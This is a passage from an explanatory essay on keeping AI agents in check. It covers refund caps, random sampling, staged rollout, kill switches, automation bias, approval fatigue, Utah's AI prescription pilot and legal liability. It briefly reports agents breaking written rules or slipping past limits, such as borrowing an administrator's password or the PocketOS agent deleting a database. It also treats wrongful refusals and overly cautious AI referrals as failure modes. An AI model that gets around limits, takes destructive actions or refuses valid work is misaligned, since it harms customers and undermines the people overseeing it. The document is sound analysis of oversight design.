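Comparison with the past works best on small categories. The clearance mistake raises total payouts by 8%, which a busy week could explain, but it raises refunds on clearance items from zero to 80 a day. Choosing the categories in advance is difficult. A retailer that watches 200 categories, each with a 1% daily chance of a false alarm, will average two false alarms a day, and staff will soon stop reading the alerts.

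Random sampling doesn't depend on guessing the category. The clearance mistake makes about 7% of the agent's payments wrong. A clerk who knows the clearance rule and checks 50 random payments a day against it has a 98% chance of finding at least one wrong payment on the first day. The checks take 100 minutes a day. If a mistake affected only one payment in 1,000, the same clerk would need about 60 days to have a 95% chance of finding it.

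| Mistake | Effect on payouts | What is likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters $6,000 instead of $60 | One very large payment | Cap per refund |
| The agent pays the same order repeatedly | Payments per minute jump | Cap per order, then the rate limit |
| The agent approves every request | They double | Hourly comparison, then the daily cap |
| The agent overlooks the clearance exception | They rise by 8% | Sampling, or a count of clearance refunds |
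| The agent refuses 80 valid requests a day | They fall by 8% | Sampling of refusals, or complaints |
| The agent overpays some customers and underpays others | They hardly change | Sampling |

A cap has no effect on the last two mistakes. An agent that wrongly refuses people saves the retailer money, so the finance department won't question it.

### Starting with a few cases

The retailer can also limit how many requests the agent handles at first. If it sends a random 5% of requests to the agent and the rest to clerks, the agent handles 100 a day, and one clerk can check all of them in under three and a half hours. About four will concern clearance items, so the clerk should see the mistake almost at once. Until then, the mistake costs $240 a day instead of $4,800.

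Rarer mistakes take longer to appear. As with the replays, the retailer needs about 3,000 requests to be fairly sure of seeing a one-in-1,000 mistake, which takes 30 days at this rate. It might stay at 5% for a month, move to 25% for another, and then hand over the rest. The requests have to be chosen at random, because if managers give the agent the easy ones first, the trial shows only that it can handle easy requests.

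Later changes should also start with a small share of requests, because a new model version or a rewritten policy page can introduce a fault into a system that has worked for a year. Someone also has to be willing to act on the results. Robodebt's pilots also produced warning signs, but the government went ahead anyway.

### A legal model from the stock market

American law already requires such limits for fast automated trading systems. Stockbrokers used to let some customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without the broker checking them first. A faulty trading program could run up debts in seconds that the broker would have to cover. In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which ended the practice.

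The rule requires a broker to have controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if the order would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders whose price or size looks like an error or that appear to be duplicates. Staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades.

With limited exceptions, these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer who writes the trading program can't also loosen its limits. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule and that the review took place.

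Most of this applies to the refund agent. The payment system would check each refund against the caps before paying it, and reject apparent duplicates. Neither the agent nor the company that supplies it could change the caps. Once a year, the retailer's chief executive would sign a statement that the caps work and that someone has tested them. The model behind the agent may change several times in a year, so the retailer would do well to repeat the tests after each change.

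The rule was in force when Knight Capital's software failed in 2012. The SEC found that the account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but that Knight had not connected this limit to any automated control over the firm's total exposure. That year's certificate from the chief executive stated only that Knight had processes in place to comply. Recording a limit in a settings page or a signed document doesn't enforce it, so the limit needs to be tested by trying to exceed it. The retailer could send its payment system a dummy refund of $10,000 and check whether the system rejects it.

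### Stopping is different from undoing

When an agent reaches a cap or sets off an alarm, something has to stop it. Stopping the agent prevents further harm but doesn't recover money already sent. It may also leave a task half-finished, with the customer paid but the stock record unchanged. That task belongs on the same list as a failed compensation.

Wang and colleagues analyzed 95 failed runs and found that returning the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. For example, if the refund agent's instructions omit the clearance exception, restarting the agent would not correct the error.

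In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a system that tracks research jobs in which models are training, taking tests or processing data, and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's wider safeguards, from sealed-off training to monitoring after release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on that post, OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

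A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the halt in more detail. Monitoring software sends Control Room the identity of the job to stop. The next time that job requests model output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and blocks the request if it doesn't. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of recent permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, jobs get no output until it works again.

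Engineers call this last feature failing closed. It is right for research on models that might be dangerous, and it would also suit the refund agent, since customers can wait an hour for their money. It would be a poor choice for an agent that keeps a hospital's power supply running.

The 35 seconds start only after a person or system decides to stop the job. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, notes that an earlier alert at OpenAI had not led to the expected stop. The refund agent normally makes less than one payment in 35 seconds, so a slow halt would hardly matter, but slow detection could cost thousands of dollars. Knight, at the rate it was losing money, would have lost about $6 million in 35 seconds.

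Control Room also acts on the model's output. Cutting off that output wouldn't by itself stop a deletion program that an agent had already started. The retailer should be able to revoke the agent's payment key as well, because that stops its payments even if part of the agent is still running.

### How many organisations can stop an agent?

In December 2026 the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) published its first survey on trust in AI agents, carried out with Oxford Economics among 1,754 senior business and government leaders. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 65% could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately and 52% had real-time oversight of most or all of their agents. Agents could start financial transactions at 21% of the organisations.

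Fewer than half of chief executives told EY that their organisation could shut an agent down at once, a lower share than in the whole group, according to International Business Times' *AI Agents Can Do Many Things, But Who's In Control?* (2026). They may know less than their technical staff about which switches exist, or the technical staff may be describing switches that nobody has tried. The survey didn't test whether respondents could do what they said, so the 65% could be too high.

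The most quoted figure, from EY, is that 99% of respondents had at least one problem or near miss with an agent in the past year. It means little because EY didn't ask how serious the problems were, so a misspelt email that someone corrected could count alongside a deleted database.

EY also found that only 6% of organisations could monitor, detect and recover from problems across most or all of their agents. Of those that had seen an agent act incorrectly, 77% in this group said they had stopped every such action from taking effect, compared with 62% in the rest of the sample. But this group has only about 105 organisations, and organisations can't report errors they didn't notice.

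EY has a commercial interest in these results because it sells services that help companies control AI risk. For example, McLain (2026), who leads EY's AI work on technology risk in the Americas, writes about a "confidence gap" in AI governance in *AI governance has entered its next phase*. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but EY chose the questions. Its headline finding is that organisations with the controls it recommends report greater savings, but this may be because better-run companies have both the controls and the savings.

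### When limits get in the way

The main objection to tight limits is that they remove the benefit of an agent. If the refund agent can pay only refunds up to $20 without approval, clerks will handle most of the requests and the retailer will pay for both the clerks and the agent. In an IBM survey reported by EconoTimes, 75% of respondents said governance, risk or compliance had already delayed AI-driven action.

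People also tend to look for ways around tight limits. A manager with 600 refunds waiting may lend the agent an administrator's password for the day. Agents also get around limits on their own, as some did with the administrator's password in Kaya and colleagues' experiment. A limit that blocks legitimate work therefore weakens the other limits, because it gives staff and agents a reason to find a credential with more access.

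The retailer can raise a limit once the agent has a good record. Suppose the agent has paid 3,000 refunds of up to $100, a clerk has checked them all, and none was seriously wrong. The retailer can then be 95% confident that the true rate of serious mistakes is below about one in 1,000. If the same rate applied to refunds of up to $300, the expected loss would be at most 30 cents per refund, while a two-minute check by a clerk paid $30 an hour costs a dollar. The retailer could then raise the limit to $300 and check only a sample, because checking every refund would cost more than it saved.

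EY's survey fits this argument. Among organisations with full controls, 54% were willing to let agents carry out financial transactions without prior approval, compared with 33% of the others. The survey can't show whether the controls or the willingness came first, and confident managers may both buy more controls and give agents more freedom.

The weak point in the calculation is the assumption that the error rate stays the same. Larger refunds involve different products and attract more determined fraud, and a dishonest customer who learns of the new $300 limit will ask for $299. The retailer should therefore check the first few thousand refunds between $100 and $300 as carefully as it checked the small ones. It should also return to the old limit whenever the model or its instructions change, because the clean record came from the previous version.

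## When does human approval prevent harm?

Permissions and caps often allow wrong payments as well as right ones, so many organisations add an approval step, where the workflow waits for a person to allow an action. Suppose a clerk has to approve the refund agent's $90 payment for one returned $30 shirt. To stop it, the clerk needs time to read the case, a screen that shows the warehouse scan as well as the amount, knowledge of the refund rules, and real freedom to refuse.

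Any of these four conditions can be missing. A clerk who approves 1,000 payments in an eight-hour day has 29 seconds for each. If the screen asks only whether to refund $90 on order 58213, even a careful clerk will approve it. A new clerk may not know that the retailer refuses refunds on clearance items. A clerk who has to fill in a form for every refusal, or whose manager counts completed refunds, soon learns to rarely refuse. If each condition holds in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all four hold in only 66% of cases.

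### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with enough time and knowledge may trust the machine too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, explicitly mentions automation bias.

In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received GPT-4o's suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% with the unaltered suggestions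 and 73.3% with the flawed ones. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may have arisen because good suggestions helped one group, rather than because bad ones harmed the other. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, describes a stricter measure in which reviewers answer before seeing the AI's answer, and researchers count how often they abandon a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. The retailer could use this measure by having clerks enter the refund they would pay before they see the agent's figure.

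Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

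*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy items, members of the public followed it an estimated 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%. People's background in AI and beliefs about it made no detectable difference. The cadets may have done better because of their training, their motivation or some other difference, and the comparison can't separate these explanations.

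Researchers find less automation bias among people doing their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, while the four that didn't find it all tested experts on familiar work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a real-world trial in which physicians' notes looked much the same with and without the chatbot, so the physicians were apparently not copying its assessments. But nobody planted errors in that trial, so it doesn't show whether the physicians would have caught one.

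The design of the approval screen also affects how often people correct the AI's mistakes. In an experiment cited in the safety report, 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one when the correction took extra effort. Refusing a refund should therefore take no more clicks than approving it.

Warnings can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, half saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each suggestion. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings came from three models from different families. The researchers had deliberately inserted the errors in ChatGPT's suggestions, so those models were not especially likely to make the same ones. The ratings would probably help less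 with natural errors, since different models often make the same mistakes.

### Approval fatigue

The physicians in these trials judged six cases each, but a programmer supervising a coding agent may answer a hundred permission prompts in a day. People then stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The newsletter Resilient Cyber had quoted an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. The increase may mean that users have become less careful, or that the agent now proposes fewer bad commands.

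If 97% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer will accept 97% of them, so a 97% acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. To measure whether reviewers are paying attention, someone has to plant a command that they should refuse.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. A clerk who starts at nine and reviews a refund every two minutes would reach the fiftieth by 10:40.

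An automated check, in which a model reviews each tool call, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943, so the testers would have added about half a percentage point to the share blocked.

These figures may understate how well people protect their own systems, because the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, though they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic published the results to justify a change to its product, and it didn't report how often the automated check wrongly blocks safe commands. That rate matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Still, the testers caught only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, so the true rate could be much higher and approval prompts would still not look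 like strong protection.

Many users had already stopped approving each command. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for system commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts off. In August it made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. It still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

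### How often is a person involved?

Anthropic also published the widest field data on agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard (such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement), and 0.8% appeared irreversible.

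The 73% is an upper limit. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand, they found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Involvement also covers much more than approving the particular action. However, a person may review an agent's work later, outside the material Claude could see. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks but 67% for the most complex, where people would have had the most to check.

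Even 0.8% of this sample is about 8,000 irreversible actions. The percentage is also a poor guide to the rate in a particular business, because nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. The refund agent makes about four calls for each refund it pays, and one of them sends such an email.

Newer Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to 9%. Anthropic's researchers interpret this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening, and they warn regulators against requiring approval of every action.

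The researchers' argument fits programming better than payments. A programmer can watch an agent edit a file for several minutes, run the program and undo the edit. The refund agent sends a payment in about a second, so the customer has the money by the time a clerk interrupts. The researchers note that software is unusually easy to test and review before release.

### When a recommendation is already a decision

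A person may formally make every decision and still have almost no influence on the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this in its December 2023 SCHUFA ruling (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and the lender had made the decision.

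The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court also worried that applicants would lack protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, because they would have to seek an explanation from a bank that didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

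As a result, the GDPR's restrictions can apply to the company that produces the score. The law generally forbids decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing, unless a contract makes them necessary, legislation authorises them or the person explicitly consents. An organisation therefore can't rely on having a human sign the letter. It has to check how often that human departs from the machine's answer, and in particular whether they do so when the answer is wrong.

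UnitedHealth, a large American health insurer, used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care after leaving hospital. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private insurance under the federal programme for older people. In 2023, families of patients sued, alleging that the company used the tool to deny care in breach of its insurance agreements, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026). Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that the families also claimed that the tool overrode physicians and that families had to pay for care themselves.

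UnitedHealth replies that it uses the tool only as "a guide", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*. The same article describes an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that managers had set employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, or less than five hours for a projected stay of 20 days. If the goal applied to an average over many patients, an employee could keep one patient longer only by sending another home earlier. An employee with such a goal might have the time, records and training to disagree with the tool, but little freedom to do so.

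Nobody has yet proved this in court. Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025) explains that the judge dismissed several claims but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth broke the terms of its own coverage documents. The case may therefore depend more on what those documents promised about how the company would decide than on the tool's accuracy. Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over some or all of the material in six of seven disputed categories. The two sides were still preparing their evidence on 1 September, when the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let the company amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts.

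### Choosing what a person approves

The table compares four designs that differ in where the retailer puts its clerks, assuming that a review takes two minutes and that one refund in ten is over $100.

| Design | Clerk time | Effect on the clearance mistake | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every payment | 33 hours a day | Clerks who know the rule can stop it | Attention falls as the prompts pile up |
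| Approve refunds over $100 | 3 hours 20 minutes a day | Most wrong payments go through | Small errors can repeat |
| Approve the agent's instructions once | An hour or two per revision | A manager may notice the missing exception before launch | Wrong amounts in single payments go through |
| Review 50 requests afterwards | 1 hour 40 minutes a day | Likely to find it on the first day | The money has already gone |

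A formula can help decide which actions should require human approval. Let p be the share of actions that are wrong, L the average loss from a wrong action, q the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops, and c the cost of a review. Approval saves money if p × L × q is greater than c.

A two-minute review costs the retailer $1. While the agent is overlooking the clearance exception, about 7% of its payments are wrong and each wrong payment loses $60, so the expected loss per payment, p × L, is about $4.44. Review then saves more than it costs if the clerk stops more than 23% of the wrong payments. At the 13.6% that Anthropic measured, it would lose money. If only one payment in 1,000 is wrong, p × L is 6 cents, so review costs more than it saves even if the clerk stops every error. For a $3,000 refund with that same error rate, p × L is $3, and review is worth its cost if the clerk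 stops more than a third of the errors.

This supports requiring human approval for large refunds. Reversibility also matters, because L is smaller when the retailer can recover the money. But Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs and found that a rule requiring approval for every change that isn't fully restorable would cover nearly all changes.

For other work, it can help to base the need for approval on who an action will affect. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who lets Claude Code do all his own coding without approvals. When it reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he goes back to checking each action, because a careless comment to another team is harder to take back than a mistake in his own files.

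People also seem to engage more with plans than with single steps. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. A plan contains more to disagree with, and a user may reject one just to add a detail, so these figures don't measure how many more errors plan review catches. But a manager who reads the refund instructions before launch has a chance to notice that they don't mention clearance items.

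### Checking a sample afterwards

Suppose a clerk reviews 50 random requests each evening, and a fault affects 4% of requests. The chance that the sample contains at least one faulty case is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%. A sample of payments alone would be more likely to include one that the agent wrongly cleared, but a sample of all requests also covers those it wrongly refused.

The clerk also has to recognise the fault. If the clerk spots a faulty case with probability q, the chance of finding at least one becomes 1 − (1 − 0.04q)⁵⁰. That chance is 64% if q is 50%. If q is 13.6%, it falls to 24%, and the retailer would wait about four days on average for the clerk to find one, at a cost of $4,800 a day.

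The formula assumes that a clerk who misses one case might still spot the next. A clerk who has never heard of the clearance exception will miss every such case, however large the sample. The retailer can measure q by slipping invented cases with known errors into the sample. If a clerk finds 30 out of 60, q is about 50%, and the clerk needs either more time or a better briefing. The same test would show whether an approval step before payment catches errors.

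### Utah's prescription pilot

In Utah, the company Doctronic is testing AI prescription renewals under an agreement that moves from reviewing each renewal before it goes through to reviewing a sample afterwards. State and federal law technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah officials waived those requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

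The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the system to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system can't prescribe a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) puts the number of permitted drugs at 192, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

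A patient first proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The system compares this with a prescription database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It passes doubtful cases to a physician, and both the patient and the pharmacist can ask for one. Physicians review the system's renewals in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
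|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Phase two still offers some protection, because a physician who finds a mistake the next day can telephone before the patient has taken much of a 90-day supply. Phase three offers less, because the physician might not see a mistake until several weeks later. If the system renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month, a 5% sample would contain 50, with the same 87% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 4% of renewals.

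The phases also include too few patients to reliably detect rare harm. If 250 patients passed without a serious error, the state could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about one in 83. After 1,250 patients with none, the limit would be about one in 417. The agreement lists measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but the list includes no score the system must reach before review is relaxed.

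Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommendations, but the second review could only raise the approval rate because it covered only cases the first physician had not approved. When the system sent a clinical case to a physician instead of renewing, physicians considered this overly cautious 31% of the time.

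These numbers are encouraging, but the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged recommendations the AI had already made, which is when automation bias appears. They also relied on information the AI had gathered. If it failed to ask about a new symptom, the physician might have no way to know. A better test would have independent physicians interview some of the patients afresh and decide before seeing the AI's answer.

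The state has begun to address part of this. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated slide deck for the medical board, reports that an independent evaluation has started and that the state has removed one drug from the list. According to the slides, physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that, after about three months of use, nobody had reported a serious safety incident and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

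Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the system was often overly cautious and that the company can tune it to approve more renewals. That may help patients, but the extra approvals would be in borderline cases, which physicians have not yet seen the system approve. Physicians should review those cases in advance for a while, even if the pilot no longer requires advance review for other renewals.

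In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician still reviewed every refill. This answers the worry about phase one but not about later phases. The two have since formed a joint working group, according to Fierce Healthcare.

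Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one. Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, which is much weaker than the complete review in the agreement. The state can amend the terms in writing, but the difference needs an explanation before phase two starts.

It is also unclear when the agreement ends. It lasts 12 months, but OPEN MINDS's *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* dates its signing to October 2025, while the medical board dates it to 6 January 2026. On 9 October 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots, alongside newer ones from Legion, Nolla and August AI. The state's wider programme now includes acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, with outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push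 with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026).

Utah is also trying to define approval in law. *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes a draft for the 2027 session that the state's AI office and a legislator published on 24 November. Under the draft, a review counts as meaningful only if a licensed clinician has assessed "the specific output for the specific individual" before the patient receives it. A physician's review of a renewal in phase one could meet that definition, but a review after the patient has collected the pills could not.

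## Who answers for the damage, and who pays?

After an agent causes a loss, one person may take the blame while somebody else pays. For example, a clerk who approved a $90 refund for a $30 shirt may get a warning, while the retailer loses $60. Courts deal mainly with the money, and they decide who pays by looking at what each party promised, what it controlled and what it could have prevented.

### What each party controlled

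Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, divides control over an agent into three layers. The developer sets the agent's instructions and decides when it must ask for confirmation, the deployer connects it to data and credentials, and the user makes the immediate request. Brinsa adds that "developer" is too vague a word, because the company that trains a model and the company that builds a product on it control different things. The PocketOS deletion involved at least five parties:

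| Party | At PocketOS | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Anthropic | How the model tends to behave when a task goes wrong |
| Tool maker | Cursor | The agent's standing instructions, and which commands need confirmation |
| Infrastructure provider | Railway | What a token permits, how fast a deletion takes effect, where the backups are |
| Deploying organisation | PocketOS | Which files the agent could read, and whether another copy of the data existed |
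| Employee | Whoever gave the agent its task | The wording of the task, and how closely to watch the agent |

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That could be Railway or PocketOS. Railway added its 48-hour delay within days of the deletion, so it could probably have added it earlier at modest cost. PocketOS could have kept a recent copy of its database with another company. Railway and its customers would each have less reason to take such precautions if the other always paid for the loss. Many courts therefore divide a loss according to each party's share of the fault.

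To decide whether a party was at fault, American judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A party that skips a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the harm. Suppose the refund agent develops a fault and wrongly refuses 80 valid requests a day, which costs customers $4,800. Checking 50 requests a day takes about $50 of a clerk's time. If the check would catch the fault, the retailer is negligent to skip it when the chance of the fault on a given day is above about 1%. In a real case, the two sides would argue mostly about P, because nobody has reliable rates for agents' mistakes.

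### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the system. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator absorbs blame that would otherwise reach the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had only minutes to make sense of a confusing situation.

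In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, and that Uber disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. They also found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for a criminal case against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

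Elish's idea doesn't excuse every operator. Vasquez had some control, since she could have watched the road and braked. But only Uber could have reconnected the emergency brake or put a second person in the car, and Vasquez alone received criminal punishment.

Brinsa gives an office example in which an employee asks an agent to resolve a complaint and expects a draft reply. But the employer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the developer has set it to send without confirmation, so the agent emails private information to a stranger. A manager who looks only at the prompt will blame the employee, who may not have known that the agent could send anything.

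Blaming the wrong person is unfair and leaves the cause in place. If the retailer disciplines a clerk who had 29 seconds for each payment and couldn't see the warehouse scan, the next clerk will make the same mistake. The retailer should first check whether the clerk had a real chance to stop the payment. The same check is useful whenever a company blames an incident on "user error", as Amazon did.

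### Blaming the AI

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the opposite danger in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible for a machine only as far as they can predict and control it, so if a machine learns its own behaviour, its mistakes may be nobody's fault. In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum had listed barriers to accountability for computers. They included the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that each can blame another, and the habit of using the computer as a scapegoat.

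Matthias's gap is mainly about moral blame. The law has long made people pay for some harms even when nobody deserves blame. An employer usually pays for harm that a careless employee does at work, even if the employer chose and trained that employee well. Similarly, the retailer profits from the refund agent and decides how much power to give it, and both are good reasons to make the retailer pay for the agent's mistakes.

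A small Canadian case shows how a company might try to avoid this. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. It also linked to a page with the real policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, and Air Canada refused a partial refund.

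In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada denied being liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, and that customers don't have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

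*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* is a narrow decision, though people often cite it as a rule about AI agents. In an email to other legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada didn't explain its argument, describe how the chatbot worked or produce the contract terms it relied on. The chatbot only gave information, and Moffatt won because relying on that information was reasonable. If a refund agent wrongly tells a shopper that clearance items are returnable, the retailer could be liable in the same way. But if the agent silently refuses a valid refund, the customer hasn't relied on anything it said and would need a different claim, such as breach of contract.

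### California's ban on one defence

California has since put part of this principle into statute with Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This applies to the retailer as well as the companies that supply its model and software.

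The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The ban doesn't make anyone automatically liable, because a plaintiff still has to prove a case under existing law. A defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was more at fault.

Foreseeability will probably be the hardest of these to separate from the banned defence. A company might say, "We could not have predicted that the model would do this," which is close to saying that the model acted on its own. But this argument gets weaker with every published incident. After the PocketOS incident, companies that leave a powerful token where their agent can read it will find it hard to claim surprise.

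### The Federal Trade Commission's position

At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, rejected the idea that AI agents are independent actors. He objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" and said nobody asks what to do about a tool that does what someone told it to do. According to Brinsa, Ferguson also said that when companies had claimed a system slipped out of human control, the audit trails later showed that it had followed its instructions.

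PocketOS doesn't fit that description, because its agent broke its written rules. But as Brinsa points out, the agent never went beyond the access it had. People supplied that access, so Ferguson's conclusion can be right even when his description of the facts is wrong.

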